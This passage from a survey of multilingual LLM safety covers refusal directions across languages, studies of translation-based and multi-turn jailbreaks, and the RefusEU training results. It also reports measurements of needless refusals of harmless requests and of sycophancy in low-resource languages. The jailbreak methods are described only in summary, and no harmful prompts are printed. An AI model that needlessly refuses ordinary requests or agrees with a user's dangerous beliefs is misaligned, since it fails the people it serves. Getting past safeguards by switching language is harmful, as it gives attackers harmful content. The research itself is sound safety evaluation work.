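Strengthening the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction was also close to the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions differed more from it. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own.

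The number of speakers doesn't explain this, because Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian. Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, a language with far more text. Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi, checked the machine translations, so some mistakes may remain in the Bashkir and Tajik prompts.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and then wrote a second version of each in local idiom. The researchers measured how much of the English signal survives in language $\ell$ as

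$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}},$$

where $r$ is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. At 100%, harmful content in Hausa would move the model as far along the English direction as harmful content in English does. In the twelve pairs of language and model that the paper tabulates, the literal translations kept less than 10% in eleven, and the value was negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with 27%.

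On this measure, the main obstacle is the language itself, and using local idiom made little difference by comparison. For Llama in Swahili, the figure was 27.3% with literal prompts and 27.7% with localised ones.

These percentages have no baseline, because Oppong and colleagues didn't compute them for a well-served language. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that German or Thai would be a suitable comparison, although Oppong and colleagues argue that none exists for models of this size. The models also split Amharic into many small fragments, which may distort its activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

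Oppong and colleagues also estimate that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. They base this estimate on the probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so it can miss refusals worded differently. Aziz and colleagues used a judge model and different prompts, and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic.

### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

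Aziz and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones. To locate the failure, the researchers computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored low-resource prompts on it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

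Harmful prompts in Khmer or Amharic tended to score higher than harmless prompts in the same language but lower than harmful prompts in English or French, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

A little data was enough to correct much of the miscalibration in how models refuse prompts in low-resource languages. The researchers built a classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then strengthened the harmfulness direction for prompts it judged harmful and removed it for the others. They measured the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Averaged over the models and the six low-resource languages, this difference rose from 34 points to 44 with no examples in the target language, and to 54.5 with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. For Llama, it fell from 26.6 points to 19.0 without target-language examples, but rose to 41.5 with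 the 64 examples.

The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so a classifier could partly be detecting differences in subject or style instead of harmfulness. On two other safety benchmarks, the best classifier for Gemma was still right more than 90% of the time. The best one for Llama was right 56% of the time on the Indonesian benchmark before calibration, when guessing would give 50%.

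In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reduced this problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were nearly the same as the English one (a similarity of about 0.90, where 1 is identical), but the languages diverged in later layers.

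Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each word fragment through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. In the middle of the model, the sub-networks most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages, but at the end they overlapped no more than chance would predict. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal throughout the model's answer, 65% of harmful answers became refusals, while the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. The harm signal was at least 50% stronger in English than in any of the Indian languages, so the model's recognition of harm wasn't perfect.

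### Do these findings conflict?

Studies of how refusal carries over mostly cover different languages. The shared refusal mechanism works well among languages in which a model already refuses, but less well in Belarusian and worse still in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Sarvam-30B recognises harm in Tamil, which its developer built it to read, whereas small general-purpose models often can't state what a request in a low-resource language means.

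Swahili and Amharic are harder to judge because tests by Oppong and colleagues and by Aziz and colleagues led to different conclusions. Some of that disagreement is only apparent. If every harmful Amharic prompt moved the model a twentieth as far as its English counterpart, Oppong and colleagues' measure would give 5%, but a classifier with the right threshold might separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

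The negative values are harder to reconcile. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones on the English direction, whereas Aziz and colleagues found the opposite order on theirs. The teams used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages while Oppong and colleagues used only English. Neither team applied both measures to the same prompts. Some information about harm therefore seems to survive in Swahili, but it is less certain that it survives in the form English refusals depend on.

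### What a few examples in other languages add

All of these researchers examined finished models, which developers may have trained on some Swahili or Tamil refusals. To learn how far English refusal training carries over, researchers have to do the training themselves. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Bridges Safety?*, after tracing "safety pathways", chains of connected units across layers that are active during refusals. English shares some of these pathways with each of the other languages. Languages that shared more of them with English were safer to begin with, and disrupting the shared pathways weakened refusals far more than disrupting a random set of units of the same size.

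Their derivation also gives a clearer idea of what $t$ depends on. Take one small training step on English safety examples together with Swahili ones that have weight $\alpha$. The loss on Swahili changes by about

$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{en}}\cdot g_{\text{sw}}+\alpha\lVert g_{\text{sw}}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and each $g$ is the gradient for one language, which describes how its loss responds to changes in the weights of the shared pathways. The first term is transfer. It helps Swahili if the two languages call for similar changes, does nothing if the changes are unrelated, and does damage if they conflict. The second term is the contribution of Swahili's own examples, and it can only help. A shared pathway is therefore no guarantee of transfer, since English and Swahili might need opposite changes to it.

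Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights on these pathways, once with English data and once with translations added. In Gemma 2, training on English data alone lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, from 12.32% to 3.87%, and training with the translations added lowered it to 2.29%. English data alone therefore achieved more than four fifths of the reduction.

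Qwen3-8B differed in that English-only training didn't lower its rate on MultiJail. The rate was 23.39% after English-only training and 8.29% after joint training. It started at either 15.17% or 22.79%, since Miao and colleagues seem to have swapped this model's starting values for MultiJail and another benchmark.

Refusal examples can make a model safer in a language even when they are written in other languages. When the researchers left one language out of Gemma's training and tested the model on it, the attack success rate still fell from 13.65% to 2.86% in Nepali and from 13.02% to 7.30% in Bengali. The exact sizes of these drops are doubtful, because another comparison in the same paper gives Gemma's starting rate in Bengali as 20.32%. Some of joint training's advantage over English-only training may also come from its larger number of examples.

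### The RefusEU experiment

The most detailed training experiment is in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one. Language models wrote the prompts and the answers. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts.

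The researchers began with versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) that others had already modified to remove refusals. They trained these with DPO on four mixtures: English only; six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese); every language except English; and a balanced mixture of all twelve. The table gives average attack success rates. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

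| | Before training | English only | High-resource | No English | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training pairs* | *0* | *2,889* | *17,334* | *31,779* | *34,668* |
| 70B, high-resource languages | 67.17% | 1.17% | 0.59% | 1.17% | 0.17% |
| 70B, lower-resource languages | 68.69% | 9.06% | 5.18% | 2.86% | 0.77% |
| 8B, high-resource languages | 59.77% | 1.76% | 2.56% | 1.36% | 1.06% |
| 8B, lower-resource languages | 58.99% | 3.29% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.98% |

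For the 70B model, the results support the paper's conclusion that English data alone is not enough. After English-only training, the model still answered 19.80% of the harmful Slovenian prompts and 13.54% of the Slovak ones. After balanced training, it answered 1.47% and 0.71%.

The balanced mixture gave the 8B model the highest attack success rate of the four mixtures over all twelve languages, at 3.52%, although the paper's text also describes it as the best for that model. English-only training gave 2.52% and the mixture without English 2.13%. The English-only figures also appear in a separate comparison of single-language runs, so mislabelled columns probably don't explain the discrepancy. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic content, English-only training again did better than the balanced mixture in the 8B model, with 0.99% against 2.23%.

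Even the 70B result could reflect either the languages in the mixture or the amount of training. The balanced run had twelve times as many pairs as the English-only run and, because each run went through its data three times, twelve times as much training. The high-resource mixture offers a partial check. It has six times as much data as English alone but nothing in the weaker languages, and their rate fell only from 9.06% to 5.18%. The balanced mixture doubles that data and includes examples in the weaker languages, and their rate fell to 0.77%. This suggests that those examples helped beyond adding data. A proper test would divide 2,889 pairs among the twelve languages, about 240 each, but Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't run one.

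They did run an equal-sized comparison on the 8B model, training it on 2,889 pairs in one language at a time. English was the best source overall. In seven of the other eleven languages, including Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian, training on English pairs led to fewer harmful answers than training on pairs in the language itself. In the invented example, $t$ would be above 1. Latvian was the worst source, leaving an average harmful-answer rate of about 21% across the twelve languages. Even in Lithuanian, a close relative, Latvian training left a rate of 18.04%, compared with 3.41% for English training. How closely two languages are related seems to matter less here than how well the model handles the language it is trained in.

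The 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only training, 23% of its answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, and 45% of those to German prompts were in German. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. Some of the 8B model's apparent transfer may be the model switching to another language and refusing in that language. A Slovak speaker is then protected from a harmful answer but may not be able to read the refusal.

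The models' starting point probably makes transfer look easier than it is. Llama's developers had already trained them to refuse, and someone then suppressed those refusals. Restoring them with English examples may be easier than teaching refusal to a model that has never refused anything. The same process also generated both the training and test prompts, with the same categories of harm and styles of attack.

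RefusEU contains no harmless prompts, and Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. However, they had a judge model grade answers to 50 ordinary requests per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. For the 70B model in the lower-resource languages, balanced training raised fluency but lowered correctness from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5, the lowest score of the four mixtures. Fluent refusals of harmless requests would produce this pattern, but so would other damage to the model's abilities. So the mixture with the lowest attack success rate was not clearly the best for a Slovenian user.

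### How large transfer seems to be

Refusal learned in English transfers almost completely to well-resourced European languages. English-only training cut the 70B model's average attack success rate in German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese from 64% to 1.4%. In the six lower-resource languages, it removed about 87% of the harmful answers but left nearly twelve times as many as the balanced mixture did. Attack success rates in those languages still ranged from 2% in Polish to 20% in Slovenian.

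No comparable experiment isolates the effect of English refusals on Yoruba, Amharic or Tajik. In finished models, the link between refusal in English and refusal in such languages is usually weak, but it varies greatly by model. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma 2 refused 72.7% of harmful requests in Amharic, Llama 3.1 refused 9.8% and Qwen2.5 refused 4.4%. The value of $t$ for English and Amharic therefore varies by model. Gemma's higher rate could come from better transfer, more Amharic text in pretraining or Amharic safety prompts in post-training, and we can't distinguish these explanations from refusal rates alone.

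## Harmful answers and needless refusals across languages

If refusals learned in English carry over poorly to Amharic or Zulu, people who write in those languages are likely to get harmful answers more often. Researchers have measured this since 2023, when the gap between English and some other languages was very large. In later models the gap ranges from large to nonexistent, and a few models give harmful answers more often in English than in other languages.

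### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

In the best-known early test, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) took 520 harmful English instructions from a standard test set, translated them into twelve languages using only Google Translate, and sent them to GPT-4. They labelled each reply by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear. Fewer than 1% of the instructions got a harmful answer in English, but 79% got one in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani).

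The 79% rate applies to an attacker who can try an instruction in one language after another until it works. A Zulu speaker asks in Zulu, where 53% of the instructions got a harmful answer. The rate was 16% in Guarani and averaged 35% over the four languages, which is still far higher than in English or Italian (0.6%).

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes speakers from attackers. In the "unintentional" scenario, a person gets past a model's safeguards just by using their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, someone combines another language with an English text written to defeat the safeguards. The paper's dataset, MultiJail, has 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages.

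In the unintentional scenario, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the rates for the same three groups were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. When the researchers added the English jailbreak text, GPT-4's rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other nine languages.

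Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely as speakers of high-resource ones to come across harmful content unintentionally. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because most of the prompts came from a collection in which testers had set out to provoke a model. The rates therefore describe what happens once someone makes such a request, and most people may rarely make one. Some of the prompts are more ordinary, such as a question about hiding self-harm, which would most likely come from someone in distress rather than someone attacking the model. ChatGPT handled that question safely in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

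GPT-4's rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages was 10% in one test and 35% in the other, mostly because the teams picked different languages. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and got nearly the same rate (13.3% and 12.7%), although one used machine translation and the other used native speakers. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource, so it counts toward only one of the two low-resource averages.

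Yong and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal safety training data, but they acknowledge that their tests show how translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards, not why. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the explanation was a reasonable guess.

### Translated requests and later models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI with harmful requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When they sent each request as a single translated prompt, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. With only 47 prompts, the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

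Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer defeats the safeguards of such models. The contrast with GPT-4's 53% for Zulu in 2023 is striking, even allowing for the different prompts. The improvement for Swahili is much smaller than they suggest. They compare their results with a rate of 83% from Deng and colleagues, but that must be the rate with the jailbreak text added. Without it, ChatGPT's average over the three low-resource languages was 14.9% and its rate in Bengali was 28.3%, so its rate in Swahili was at most 17%.

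Conversations that spread a harmful aim over several turns drew harmful answers far more often. In English, the success rate ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. The average over the seven models was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The weakness is therefore not specific to languages other than English, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse in Afrikaans (60.0%) than in English. The choice of conversations also favours high English rates, because the 55 used came from a collection that human testers had already used successfully in English.

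The low rates in Zulu and Xhosa are not necessarily good news for speakers of those languages, since the models often replied with something unrelated or nonsensical. To check whether bad translation was the reason, Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves. The rate of harmful answers rose from 46% to 58% in Xhosa and from 49% to 62% in Zulu, which is 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points. (The paper's conclusion instead gives increases of 28.6% and 30.6%, which match neither the differences in points nor the relative changes.)

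They see this as confirmation that translation quality had held the rates down. But the rate also rose in English, from 73% to 88%, where there was no translation to improve. Unlike a fixed script, human testers can adapt to each reply. The testers also talked to only three of the seven models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Better translation probably helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from these other changes.

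All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were already old when the results appeared. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models and covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Native speakers corrected the prompts or adapted them to local circumstances. A judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled each reply as harmful, a refusal or a deflection, which neither fulfils the request nor openly declines it. The table gives percentages of replies to harmful prompts.

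| | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 24.0 |

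Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more than twice as often in the African languages as in English, so the gap still exists in some commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no gap, and Grok 4.3 gave harmful answers more often in English. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o in both columns. GPT-5.2's rates may be a little inflated, since the researchers used it to remove newly written prompts that it refused too readily.

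The rate of harmful answers can be misleading on its own. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers at similar rates in English and African languages, but it refused 56% of the English prompts and only 18% of the African ones. Much of that difference was probably due to its failing to understand the request. GPT-4's rate in Hmong in 2023 was also misleading. Only 29% of its replies were harmful, a lower share than in Zulu, but it refused just 5% of the instructions, and two thirds of its replies were unclear. Of the clear replies, 86% were harmful.

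Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the prompts in English, a language it certainly handles well, so some of its deflections in Hausa or Igbo may also be evasion rather than misreadings of the prompt.

Developers tend to test languages in which problems are less likely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. That is useful for speakers of those languages, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves in Hausa.

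### Open models in up to 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026, is a wider comparison of openly available models. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, contains translated request templates filled with either generic details or references to local groups, places or events, along with matching harmless requests to measure over-refusal. One set of prompts is based on 200 English requests and covers 60 languages, and a second is based on 500 and covers 44.

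The table gives results for seven models, in percent. The first four columns of figures come from the 60-language set and the last from the 44-language set.

| | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmful answers, localised | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 45.1 |
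| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 29.6 |

In English, Olmo 3.1 ranks among the safest of these models and Llama 3.3 ranks worst. In translation, Olmo gives harmful answers most often and Llama is in the middle. The post-training mixture that Olmo's developers published contains little multilingual data, so a plausible reason is that the model's safe behavior in English didn't transfer to other languages. Comparing finished models can't confirm this.

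Llama's lower rate outside English is hard to interpret, because Llama may be refusing more often in other languages or giving worse answers.

The comparison between English and translated prompts is also imperfect, because the English prompts are the original requests, while the translated ones also contain new details and paraphrases that can themselves change a model's answer. The second set of prompts supports the Olmo result, with a rise from 2.8% to 10.7%, but Llama's drop there is small (6.7% to 5.6%). Gemma 4's rate falls from 6.5% to 4.2% on the first set but rises from 0.8% to 3.2% on the second. A gap of two or three points for one model on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence.

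Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS both stay at or below 0.5% in every harmful column, but GPT-OSS refuses many more harmless requests, with 32% refused in the first set and 45% in the second, compared with 3.5% and 17% for Qwen3.5. Apertus 1.5 gives far fewer harmful answers in translation than its predecessor but refuses about two and a half times as many harmless requests.

Some of these refusals may be justified. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because the softened or fictional request still read as harmful. If a third of the "harmless" prompts are arguably harmful, a sensible model might refuse about as many as GPT-OSS does on the first set. The differences between models are more reliable than the absolute rates because every model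 received the same prompts. GPT-OSS refuses nine times as often as Qwen3.5 on those prompts.

### Which speakers get the needless refusals

Those over-refusal rates are averages over many languages. Tests that compare languages directly don't all point the same way.

In all 20 comparisons between English and an Indic language, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts significantly more often in the Indic language. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models refused so few harmless prompts in English (1.5% to 2.8%, depending on the model). Despite the extra refusals, speakers of Indic languages didn't consistently get better protection. For harmful prompts, 10 of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, but some favoured English and others the Indic language.

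Medical questions produced a much smaller gap. *HealMed* (2026) counted open refusals in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused about 16 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. The later GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These models now seem unlikely to refuse a Zulu speaker's medical question outright, although the answer may still be poor.

Needless refusals can also fall mainly on English speakers. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none of their Swahili equivalents. The paper suggests that the model reacts to particular English wording, which would make sense if most safety training was in English, but the study had no way to inspect the model and confirm this. If this explanation is right, overcaution failed to carry over from English to Swahili, just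 as good behavior often fails to. Weak transfer therefore spares Swahili speakers some needless refusals but also deprives them of some protection.

### Agreement with a dangerous premise

A model can also do harm without answering a harmful request, for example by agreeing with a user who wants it to confirm their belief that driving home after several drinks is safe. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts "sycophancy", and until recently they studied it almost entirely in English.

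Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities and drug use. For each prompt they prepared two replies, one that endorsed the user's view and one that declined or disagreed. They scored each reply by averaging the log probabilities the model assigned to its word fragments, and counted the case as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. Because the models generated no text, the researchers didn't have to grade clumsy Khmer or Lao. Averaging kept longer replies from scoring lower merely because of their length.

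All six models were more sycophantic in the five languages that are almost absent from typical post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in the 19 high-resource languages. The sycophancy rate rose from 24% to 35% in Llama 3.1 and from 28% to 57% in Mistral 7B. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, had a rate of about 20% in both the high-resource languages and a middle group that includes Hindi and Tamil, but 57% in the five almost absent languages. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. On dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

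Shah and colleagues describe this as models colluding with users, but most of the rates have a simpler explanation. A model that can't read Khmer has little basis for preferring either reply, so its choices should move towards 50%. The three highest rates in the Khmer group are between 55% and 57%. Incomprehension would also explain why the topic makes so little difference. The rates above 70% are too high to be random choice, but they might partly reflect wording, for example if the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's words and are easier to predict.

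The experiment is better evidence that the preference for disagreeing disappears in these languages than that a model would encourage a Khmer speaker to do something dangerous. Losing that preference could still matter, since it would have protected the user.

A related difference may appear in ordinary conversations with a much stronger model. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic analysis in which Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, with more affirmation of the user. In English and Russian, Claude more often questioned the user's assumptions. hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter on translating products, describes the Arabic answers as deferential. Warmth is not sycophancy, and users may well prefer it, but Claude could be less likely to correct a Hindi speaker's mistaken belief about a medicine.

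### Errors in the measurements

Most of these results depend on a judge model, and judges' labels differ more on harm than on refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two judges labelled the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. One labelled 6.4% of them harmful and the other 17.4%, apparently because they differed on how much practical detail makes an answer harmful. Their refusal labels matched 98% of the time.

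People later checked 185 answers from four models. The two judges matched the human labels for refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and for harmful content in 178 and 177. The prompts in this experiment were only in English, Chinese and Spanish, which judges handle well.

Model judges agree less with human labelers in other languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of bilingual people in 12 Indian languages and found an agreement of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the African test, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 1,500 replies in total. The judge agreed with them less in languages with fewer resources and in less widely supported scripts. A measured gap between languages can therefore partly reflect how well the judge handles each language.

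The direction of this error is unclear. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that judges often overestimate how well models perform in low-resource languages, which would hide part of the gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) found the opposite error. A standard evaluator detected few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested, but it missed some that a purpose-built evaluator detected, perhaps because the purpose-built one could read longer texts without cutting them off.

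Many researchers report refusal rates instead of harmful answers because refusals are easier to label. This can exaggerate the danger. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 prompts in English but only 7% in Somali. The other 93% didn't necessarily get harmful answers, because a model that doesn't refuse may just ramble, which avoids harm only by accident. In Akinode and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's refusal rate was 38 points lower in African languages than in English, but it didn't give harmful answers any more often.

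Poor translation also distorts the rates, usually by turning a dangerous request into something a model can't understand. Researchers can discard bad translations, as Marx and Dunaiski did, but their filter kept only 55 of 537 conversations and a similarly small share of the single prompts. The remaining text is what Google Translate handles well, which is probably simpler than what people actually write.

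Even an accurately translated request is still set in an English-speaking country. Akinode and colleagues found that models refused least often when prompts were adapted to African circumstances. In MSafeTemp, local details lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven models on the first set of prompts and six of seven on the second. The two findings are compatible, since fewer refusals need not mean more harmful answers, and the African adaptations also tended to be richer than the originals.

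The next MSafeTemp experiment kept the wording fixed and changed only the details. Local and generic details now led to harmful answers about equally often. But of the requests that led to a harmful answer with at least one kind of detail, fewer than half did so with both. A translated English test can therefore roughly match the overall rate of harmful answers while missing many of the requests that would produce them in, say, Uganda.

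### Attackers and ordinary speakers

Weak safeguards in one language are a problem for everybody, not only its speakers, because an attacker who speaks only English can use that language and translate the answer back. Adding a language to a model can raise the attacker's chances but never lower them. In Deng and colleagues' unintentional scenario, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6% of prompts in the average non-English language, but 27% of prompts got a harmful answer in at least one language.

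Speakers of a language such as Zulu are affected by needless refusals as well as by attackers, and measures that stop attackers can increase needless refusals. A developer could cut the attack success rate in Zulu to nearly zero by having the model refuse most requests in Zulu. English-speaking attackers would then rarely get harmful answers by writing in Zulu, but Zulu speakers would lose most of the assistant's help with ordinary requests.

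A model can also harm ordinary speakers by wrongly answering questions that nobody would want it to refuse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites work by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. GPT-OSS almost never gave a harmful answer in MSafeTemp, but the attack success rate covers only responses to harmful requests, so it doesn't count wrong answers about whether a product is safe. More refusal training wouldn't help here, because the Hausa speaker needs a correct answer, which takes knowledge of the local product as well as care.

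The same review cites an experiment in which prompts that mixed several languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. The researchers mixed the languages deliberately, but a filter that treated all such mixing as suspicious would also flag the everyday speech of many bilingual people.

How often ordinary speakers receive harmful answers is unknown. Researchers chose or wrote the prompts in nearly all of these tests, so a 33% rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts could mean thousands of harmful answers a day or hardly any, depending on what people ask. Developers could find out from their conversation logs, at least for languages in which they can recognise a harmful answer.

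## Speakers of non-standard English

Counting the languages in a prompt mixture puts everyone who writes English into one group. UltraChat, Zephyr's fine-tuning dataset, is 99.9% English, but that figure doesn't show whether its prompts resemble the English of Chicago, Lagos or Delhi. Varieties of English differ in grammar as well as accent. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Singlish, an English-based creole from Singapore, draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil and ends many sentences with particles such as "lah". An all-English mixture could still favour some English speakers over others.

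### Unequal gains from the same training

Ryan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with transcripts of a guessing game. One player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words, and a partner tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers kept only games the partner had won, cut each transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the word.

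Before post-training, Llama 2 got around 5% correct and Mistral around 8%, with little difference between the three groups. SFT helped all three, but it helped Americans most. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two models that started from Mistral.

| | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (UltraChat data) | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat (mixed data) | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

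Among the chat models tested, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points, up from about one point before post-training. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning added little.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that SFT creates the disparity. But a model that gets only 8% right fails almost everyone, so it will look fair. SFT may have taught the models to follow the instructions, which exposed a difference in understanding that came from pretraining. The three groups also played different games, so the Indian transcripts may have been harder for reasons unrelated to dialect.

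Comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much the choice of mixture matters. They share a pretrained model but were then trained on different data, which for OpenChat included conversations that users had with ChatGPT. OpenChat's mixture was better for everyone but not much fairer, since Indian speakers got a little over half of the American gain with both models. A mixture with plenty of Indian English might have closed the gap, but Ryan and colleagues counted languages, not dialects, so we don't know how much Indian English either mixture contained.

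### How a reward model can pass on a dialect preference

Preference tuning could disadvantage dialect speakers if the reward model scores answers differently when a prompt or an answer is in dialect. Whether this affects the assistant depends on what the reward model penalises. For a given prompt $x$, the assistant that maximises the reward minus the drift penalty gives each answer $y$ a probability

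$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores every answer two points lower when the user writes in African American English. This multiplies the probability weight of every possible answer to that prompt by $e^{-2/\beta}$. The factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so the penalty has no effect on the ideal assistant. Dialect changes the ideal assistant only if it changes the differences between the answers' scores, for example because the reward model misinterprets the question or gives lower scores to answers written in dialect.

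In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in 17 open reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They applied rules for the grammar and spelling of African American English to the prompts and both answers. Speakers of the dialect had validated the rules in earlier work, but rated the respelled text only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

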